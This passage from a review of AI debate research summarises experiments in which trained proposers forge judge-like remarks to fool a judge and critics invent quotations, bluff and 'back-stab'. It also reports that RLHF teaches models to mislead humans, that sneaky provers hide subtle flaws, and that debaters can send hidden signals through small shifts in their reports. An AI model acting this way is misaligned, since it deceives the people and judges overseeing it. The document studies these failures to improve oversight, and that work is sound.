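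Training made consultants more persuasive too. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time at first and about 50% by the end, but its accuracy showed no clear trend. If its accuracy did not change, its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers must each have risen by about 14 percentage points.

Arnesen and colleagues then asked why debate does better than consultancy. They added two versions of consultancy, each giving the judge one more feature of debate. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

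| Format | What the judge has to go on | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two separate consultancies, one for each answer, with the judge's probabilities averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants' speeches side by side, though neither consultant has seen the other's | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters' speeches side by side, with second speeches that can reply to the first | 77% |

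Ensembling corrects for a judge who is too trusting by averaging the judge's probabilities from two consultancies, one for each answer. Suppose the judge assigns the correct answer a 90% probability when a consultant defends it, but only 30% when a consultant defends the wrong answer. The average is 60%, so the judge gets the question right despite being fooled in the second consultancy. Double consultancy goes further by letting the judge compare the two cases directly.

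The remaining gap between double consultancy and debate is two points. Debaters' replies to each other could explain it, but so could training, because the models in all three consultancy formats had learned to argue alone. One-turn sessions separate the two explanations. Nobody can reply in them, so a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every version of the debate-trained model than with any version of the consultancy-trained one, though the difference from the final consultancy-trained model wasn't statistically significant. Judges were also no more accurate after two-turn debates than after one-turn debates, so the replies seem to have contributed little. The remaining advantage probably came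 from training against an opponent.

The speeches changed in ways that fit this explanation. Over the course of training, debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while consultants came to use 70% fewer quotations, although the consultants' decline was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. An unsupported claim looks weak next to a well-supported one, but a consultant's judge never sees the two side by side.

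The researchers also tested the arguments on GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

### Training the answer as well as the argument

Both of these projects assigned the debaters' sides, so training could improve their arguments but not their answers. To train a model to give better answers, researchers have to let it choose them. However, in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that when two debaters chose their own answers, they often proposed essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued over trivial details. The researchers therefore had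 one model, the proposer, write a solution and another, the critic, attack it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the same arrangement on competition mathematics. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model replaces the human raters used in RLHF. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the proposer (which they call the generator) and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It could see the whole problem and solve about 67% of such problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

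The judge votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining fraction, so if six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both can reason privately before they write. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right, so in effect it is always assigned to argue that the solution is wrong. When the solution is correct, the critic is rewarded for defending a false claim, just like a debater assigned the wrong answer. This happens more often as the proposer improves. Once the proposer is right about 75% of the time, about three quarters of the critic's assignments are false, compared with half in the earlier debate experiments.

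Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compared this with training that had no critic, and with training that took its rewards directly from the answer key.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training with the answer key, or only about two percentage points. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison is based on four training runs with a critic, three without a critic and one with the answer key.

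More importantly, after the peak, the proposer's accuracy fell without a critic even as the judge's approval kept rising, whereas with a critic it stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a method that holds its accuracy is much safer to use. Debate took longer to reach its peak because only half of the training went into the proposer's solutions and the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable.

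To track judge hacking, they measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the same for wrong solutions. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 82%, but its MCC is only 0.46 because it accepts most of the wrong solutions. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed high for much longer with one.

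Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training to look for the cycle of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. Both proposers and critics improved early on and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

### Fooling the judge when nobody objects

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

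In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer reasoned that any of the first seven letters might remain, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities. This assumes letter 9 always comes first after lunch, but the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

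The proposer followed its answer with a long imaginary review, which included "Bob can't find flaws" and, later, "Easy win." Bob was the critic's name in the instructions. The real judge repeated the reasoning approvingly and accepted 128 as the answer.

Tricks like these may spread easily during training. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the judge's approval rose faster. Rewards from the judge also carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key. Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a model could learn a general way to fool its judge from a fairly small number of problems where it works.

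### What the critics learned

The proposer didn't develop these habits when it trained with a critic, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic mainly learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, and to nitpick the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Nitpicking sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

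The first strategy could work very well. In two problems, the judge could do the mathematics once the critic pointed to a possible error. In one, the proposer found a minimum by using a boundary value that no real numbers could produce. The critic explained this in a few sentences, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the proposer. In the other, the proposer had correctly found two values for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, but the critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself about a special case. The judge again worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

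The critic bluffed much more successfully when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed, although it had both the problem and the solution and could have checked these claims.

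Letting the proposer reply made this judge's verdicts more reliable. The proposer was almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The replies also contained words in capitals and accusations, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. A reply made no difference with the normal judge. Arnesen and colleagues also found that replies added little when the judge was a capable model, so replies may mainly help judges who can't work out the answer themselves.

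### When the instructions and the reward conflict

The critics became this hostile during training. By default, their instructions described an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". A critic that found no important error was supposed to confirm that the solution was correct. Critics often did this early in training but rarely conceded anything late in training. Other critics, instructed to give the strongest evidence against the solution, ended up behaving the same way.

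The researchers also told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first it complied, often clumsily, by jumping to conclusions its own working didn't support. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training, the proposer began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

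The reward overrode both instructions, with opposite effects on honesty. The proposer usually earned the most reward by being right, but when the solution was correct, an honest verdict would lower the critic's reward.

In a third test, again with the weakened judge, the critic was told to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. It kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, which is unsurprising because the reward also encouraged attacking correct solutions. The judge often believed the critic, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

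Kenton, Janzer and colleagues regard these instructions as a mild test. A model that deceived because of earlier training, rather than because it was told to, might be harder to correct.

### Limiting what the critic can write

These results depend on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The proposer presumably had very little to learn from a judge that rejected nearly everything.

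The three limits produced similar accuracy, but critics limited to 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limit applies only to what the judge sees, so the critic can still reason at length in private. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't fit the explanation in may lose to a wrong solution. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless some rule restrains the debaters.

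To test rewarding the critic for telling the truth instead, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key. When the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved slowly. The model could evidently recognise many correct and wrong solutions, so the difficulty lay in getting the judge to agree. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide useful feedback, or too reluctant to change its mind. This method also needs an answer key, which is not available for the tasks that debate is meant for.

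Simpler ways to protect the judge did worse than training with no critic. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, the proposer learned to fool it faster. Asking for short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to more severe judge hacking. Critics that did not train alongside the proposer performed similarly to or worse than having no critic. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment had found that with best-of-*n* sampling, an unoptimised critic worked about as well as an optimised one. The difference may arise because training gives the proposer much more opportunity to adapt to a fixed critic.

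After training, the developers keep only the proposer's first solution and discard the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who must argue the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They think the method is still working as intended if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's solutions are correct and aligned. But they consider the capital letters and the talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws a disappointing version of that role.

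### A second study, with more judge hacking

Wells and colleagues trained proposers and critics at about the same time and found much more judge hacking. They used the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen3-30B in both roles. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or Qwen3-30B itself. The critic spoke once in the shorter version, while the longer one added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

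The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, accuracy was higher with a critic than without one, but lower than when the proposer trained on the answer key. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge was almost perfect from the start. That fits the finding of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic needs to be better than the judge at spotting errors.

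Meanwhile, the judges were getting worse. In the longer debates, they rejected more and more correct solutions, the weaker judge quickly and the stronger one gradually. The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for instance calling it "not sufficient as a proof". Wells and colleagues call this the spurious-critique strategy. In the longer debates, some critics also learned a strategy the researchers call a back-stab, in which the critic first said that the solution appeared correct, then used its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply, to declare it incorrect.

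The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so many of its correct solutions, probably in part because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem with each other. If an accepted solution gets a reward of 1, a rejected one gets 0, and the judge accepts only one of the eight, the average reward is 0.125. The accepted solution is then 0.875 above the average, and each of the others is 0.125 below it. The proposer can therefore learn from a very harsh judge, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge rejected all eight attempts, the proposer would learn nothing from that problem.

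Wells and colleagues attribute the critics' behaviour to the rules of the game. The critic always gains from a rejection, has no reason to be honest, and speaks last. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether this would solve the problem or only lead critics to find subtler tricks.

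### Why the two studies differ

The critic was rewarded for rejections in both studies, and it had the last word in the main experiment of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues too. Those two features alone therefore can't explain the difference, but several others might.

| | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the starting model | Mostly within its ability, given enough room to reason |
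| Critic's private reasoning | No set limit | At most 768 tokens (perhaps 550 words) |
| Critic's visible speech | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens per turn |
| Judge in the main comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Most noticeable judge hacking | Proposers without a critic, whose wrong answers the judge accepted | Critics, who got the judge to reject correct answers |

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They point out that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered its problems before training and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning. On easy problems, a critic has few real errors to find and can win mainly by making false objections sound convincing. On hard problems, the critic can still get better at finding real errors.

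The length limits probably matter at least as much. The first study's critics could think for as long as they needed but had to be brief in front of the judge. The second study's critics had little room to check the mathematics and much more room for rhetoric. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues left out the word limit, their critics also came to dominate, so the two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time to find out which matters most.

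The results of Wells and colleagues are also preliminary, because they come from one run of each method and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic. Their proposer trained without a critic never showed the collapse that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw, but longer training might have produced one.

More elaborate rules may not help if models can't learn to use them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, which theorists designed to handle obfuscated arguments. They report that the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But the models had only about a billion parameters, so the failure may be due more to the models than to the rules.

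## Does this training reward convincing argument over honest argument?

Yes, in that the reward depends on the judge's verdict and not on whether the argument was honest. A model assigned the wrong answer gets more reward the better it misleads the judge. How much this matters depends on how often opponents expose the deception and on whether the model also misleads people outside the debate.

### What the reward pays for

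Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, an arguer gains 0.68 points by moving the judge from 50% to 80% confidence in its answer, whether that answer is true or false. When sides are assigned at random, half of a consultant's training is practice at getting people to accept wrong answers.

Developers can't easily leave out the half of training that rewards arguing for wrong answers, because the method needs debaters who are skilled at deception. Michael and colleagues warn against weakening the wrong side, for example by using only models already trained to be honest. Deceptive strategies might then first appear in much more capable models, and the debaters on the correct side would never have practised against them.

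The complaint that debate rewards convincing argument over honest argument covers several dangers. A model may become better at deceiving the judge during debates. It may carry the habit into ordinary answers, where there is no opponent and nobody has warned the user. It may also learn to mislead with true statements, which an opponent looking for falsehoods could miss.

### Rewarding approval without an opponent

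Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards human approval. Their model chose its own answer and argued for it, so the experiment resembles open consultancy. On QuALITY questions, they trained Llama 2 7B with one of two reward models. One imitated human judgments from the study by Khan and colleagues, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. They also trained a second model to write programs, and rewarded it when a program passed its two easiest tests. They used so few tests to imitate human checkers, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

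Thirty-five freelancers and ten students then judged the results. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could read the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
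| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is between wrong answers to the same questions. The checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

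Before training, the story model often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Programs written after training were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first one.

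### Could the model have been right?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The training program cut each story to fit within about 480 tokens, though the stories average about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

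A model in that position can't learn to be right, so it can raise its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues gave a newer model, Llama 3.1, and its reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

They then kept the newer model but removed the full story again, and accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't call this reward hacking because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, but it did not rise much either. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. On the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

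*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's side, who argue that cutting text is common in practice and that real supervisors don't have time to read long sources either. That fairly describes many supervisors, but it doesn't explain why the model should be unable to read the source.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they argue that the experiment exaggerates how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect. In their corrected version, being right was a good way to earn more reward, and the model learned to be right more often. A debater assigned the wrong answer can improve only by becoming more persuasive, much like the model with the shortened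 stories.

### One model trained both to help and to mislead

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, deliberately trained a model to deceive. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, solved grade-school mathematics problems under instructions that randomly assigned it one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to write a correct and convincing solution, and in the "sneaky" role a wrong but convincing one. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored each solution. Training alternated between the two models, and in each round the verifier learned to recognize wrong solutions from the prover's earlier attempts.

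If *V*′ is a solution's score minus the average score for that problem and role, the reward was

- *V*′ if *V*′ is above zero and the solution fits the role
- −*V*′ if *V*′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if *V*′ is zero or below

A wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful role. In a debate, by contrast, the reward doesn't depend on the answer key, so the model gets no training signal about which of its winning arguments were deceptive.

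Early sneaky solutions contained obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single subtle flaw, such as turning a phrase from the problem into the wrong equation. People with 45 seconds per solution found the later ones harder to judge, although the prover had trained only against the small verifier. That finding comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions.

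Learning to deceive in one role therefore did not ruin the other. But the helpful solutions became less accurate towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this might be because both roles used the same network.

In another version, the prover had no assigned role and the verifier's score was its entire reward. Each round ended when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds generally delayed this drop. Unlike the model with the shortened stories, this prover had all the information it needed to solve the problems. A model that can find the right answer can therefore still be trained to give wrong ones if the judge is weak enough and the training lasts long enough.

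### When does it pay to lie to an opponent?

None of those models faced an opponent. The equilibrium argument for debate implies that lying should lose a debater more reward than it wins if opponents expose it often enough.

How often an opponent must expose lies to deter lying depends on how many points the debater loses when caught. Suppose the judge gives the debater's answer a 50% probability, and a lie would raise that to 70% if it works or lower it to 10% if the opponent exposes it. Under the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues, the debater would gain 0.49 points or lose 2.32, so lying raises the debater's expected score only if the opponent exposes the lie less than about 17% of the time.

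A debater defending a wrong answer may already be losing. Suppose the judge gives its answer a 5% probability, and a lie would raise that to 50% if it goes unexposed or lower it to 1% if the opponent exposes it. Under a logarithmic reward, lying then raises the debater's expected reward unless the opponent exposes the lie at least 59% of the time. If the reward is the probability itself, the figure is 92%, because falling from 5% to 1% barely reduces the reward. Opponents therefore discourage lying least on the side defending the wrong answer, where discouragement is most needed.

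To discourage dishonest arguments, the original debate proposal called for judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because even skilled debaters misread stories, and a judge often can't tell whether someone has lied. In some of their debates, the debater arguing for the wrong answer convinced the judge that the other debater was lying. A strict penalty would make such false accusations more valuable.

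An opponent earns its reward by changing the verdict, whether it exposes a real lie or makes a false accusation. In later training experiments, critics learned to exploit this by bluffing and condemning correct solutions. An opponent's presence encourages honesty when the judge can check the accusation, as when the opponent points to a passage in a story or a faulty line of algebra.

### Does it help that the judge knows about the assigned sides?

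Another defence is that nobody is lying. When a student on a debate team defends a policy they oppose, the audience understands that the student was given that side. Judges in these experiments likewise know that half the answers are wrong, so a speaker who says "The answer is B" is arguing an assigned side, not claiming to believe B.

This seems right about the conclusion, but it doesn't cover the evidence. The judge ignores a consultant's defense of B, since the consultant would defend B whether or not it was correct. But a quotation is useful, because the wrong side often can't find a good one.

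Suppose a consultant can find a strong supporting passage in a story 80% of the time when the assigned answer is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A judge who starts at 50% confidence in the answer should move to 80% after seeing such a passage. If the consultant invents a passage and the judge takes it as genuine, the judge still moves to 80%, despite knowing that the consultant's side was assigned. The judge can infer the consultant's motives from the assignment, but not what the story contains.

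Judges who expect consultants to invent quotations can protect themselves by trusting quotations less, but this also weakens real ones. If consultants who lack a good passage make one up in half of those cases, judges will see a quotation in 90% of sessions with a true answer and 60% of those with a false one. A judge who knows this should be only 60% confident that the answer is true after seeing a quotation. If consultants always invent a passage when they need to, judges learn nothing from a quotation, and honest consultants lose their best evidence too.

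The quote tool in the story experiments exposes such inventions, but not selective quotation. The judges told Michael and colleagues that consultancies were considerably harder to judge than debates, because they couldn't tell whether a consultant was lying outright or hiding the relevant passage.

### Are debaters like lawyers?

Courts in Britain and the United States also rely on people who argue for assigned sides. Michael and colleagues compare debaters to the "zealous advocate", a lawyer who tries to win by any strategy the rules allow. The justification is that each side will find the best evidence for its case, so the court is less likely to miss something important. Their failed consultancies illustrate this risk, because only one side had an advocate.

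They also list the main criticisms of the system. The better lawyer may win with a weaker case. American prosecutors usually have more money than the defence, and better access to laboratories and crime scenes. Lawyers can keep evidence secret and surprise the other side with it at trial. Trials take so long that many defendants accept a plea bargain against their interests. Lawyers on both sides may distort the facts, for instance in how they question witnesses.

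Some of these problems are easier to fix with models. The same model can argue both sides with the same information, and a long debate between models costs much less than a long trial. If the judge can extend the debate, surprises are less useful because the opponent may get another chance to answer. But Michael and colleagues consider it an open question whether two distorted accounts lead a judge to the truth.

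In some countries, a neutral magistrate investigates the case instead. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI magistrate would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, and supplying that incentive is the problem debate is meant to solve.

The comparison also leaves out some of the limits on lawyers. A lawyer may omit unhelpful facts but can lose their licence for forging a document. A debater in training faces only the penalties that the judge or the software imposes. Training also changes the model itself, whereas lawyers can stop arguing when they leave court.

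### What if developers keep only the answer?

If developers keep only the proposer's solutions, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues do, they may not need the debaters to be honest. A critic that bluffs during training arguably harms nobody if those solutions are correct.

One model acts as both proposer and critic, so learning to attack solutions changes the network that writes them. Users who receive the proposer therefore also receive whatever the model learned as a critic, although ordinary requests may never bring it out.

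The evidence on whether such habits spread is mixed. The proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak while the critic became more aggressive, which is reassuring about its answers to mathematics problems. The decline in the helpful solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' work is less reassuring. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and others, who found in 2025 that models that learn to exploit their rewards can become misaligned in other ways.

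Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report the model's accuracy, its reward and the judge's performance on mathematics problems. These figures don't measure whether the model would invent quotations or exaggerate more often in ordinary conversation. To test this directly, researchers could ask the model everyday questions before and after debate training, then compare it with a model trained on the same problems using the answer key.

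Examining the model's internal activity may not settle the matter. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to detect faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, and it scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. That model's internal activity may never have reflected that its programs were wrong, in which case the probe had nothing to detect.

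Keeping only the answer also works best when the answer is a number or a program, but users often want an explanation as well. The judge in the mathematics experiments ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, so a misleading explanation of a correct answer could still earn full reward.

### Winning honestly and still misleading

Even a debater that says nothing false and wins with the correct answer can choose what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Many true arguments would prove that it is, and a debater that wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can pick the ones that hint at it.

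An opponent may have little reason to object. It is rewarded for changing the verdict on whether the bridge is unsafe, and the cause of the damage doesn't affect that verdict. Correcting the hint about maintenance would leave less space for arguments that could win the debate.

Holland and colleagues also show how a correct answer can reveal something that nobody asked about. Suppose a long list contains four correct entries, three in the first half and one in the second. A program picks entries at random until it finds a correct one. Its answer is always right, but it comes from the first half 75% of the time, which hints at where most of the correct entries are. A program that can choose where to look could use its choices to send a message without giving a wrong answer.

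Their main results concern the doubly-efficient debate rules of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. In each round, one debater reports the probability of the next step in a computation. Its opponent makes a separate estimate and objects if the two are too far apart. Because both estimates contain random error, the rules have to tolerate small differences. A debater can therefore signal "yes" to some hidden question by shifting all its reports slightly up, or "no" by shifting them slightly down.

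Holland and colleagues prove that sufficiently small shifts barely change the debater's chance of winning. If the shift is Δ and there are *T* rounds, the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the judge's record reveals a fixed share of the secret. Even under the theorem's most favourable conditions, Δ must be below 1/2,400, and at that limit Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The proof shows that the loophole exists, but not that a debate of ordinary length could reveal much through it.

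As a remedy, they propose letting the opponent object to the average error over the last *N* rounds as well as to a single report. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, while a steady shift does not, so a window of 100 rounds can reveal a shift about ten times smaller than a single report can. With this rule, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, and a debater with a large enough steady shift wins at most one time in 150. The judge has to do more checking, and the guarantee covers only this one way of sending a message.

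The theory measures how much the judge could learn about the hidden question, not whether the judge ends up believing something false, and it involves no experiments with language models. Outside debate, there is evidence that training for approval can encourage paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims also became more common. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, a model told to use only accurate arguments was much less persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories, but it still raised belief in them somewhat, so checking each statement for accuracy would help but would not be enough.

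### Letting the models change their minds

Another option is to stop rewarding the models for beating each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two models try to settle their disagreement as neutral investigators would. For up to five turns, each model identified the main point in dispute and could keep its own answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then read the exchange and decided.

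The experiments used 620 instances in which two models disagreed on an expert-level question and exactly one of them was right. In the debate version, each model had to keep defending its first answer.

| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models. Its advantage was large for one pair of models (67.6% versus 46.3%) and small for the other (56.5% versus 52.2%). For the second pair, judges did best with two separate consultants (59.3%).

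The judge contributed very little. The models came to agree in at least 96% of cases, and a judge examined separately then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. So the 62.1% mostly measures how often the two models settled on the right answer. Always choosing the more accurate model in each pair would have given 64.6%, but a supervisor would first need to know which model that was.

The comparison shows that forcing capable models to defend their first answers can make a weak judge's task unnecessarily hard. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution. But the models defended their own first answers, not randomly assigned ones, so the results don't show how well either method works when a model argues against what it believes.

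Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason in good faith, and say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. They did no training, but if developers rewarded the models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the models might learn to agree on whatever the judge found easiest to believe. With a judge that accepts almost every agreement, they would be rewarded for agreeing whether or not the answer was true.
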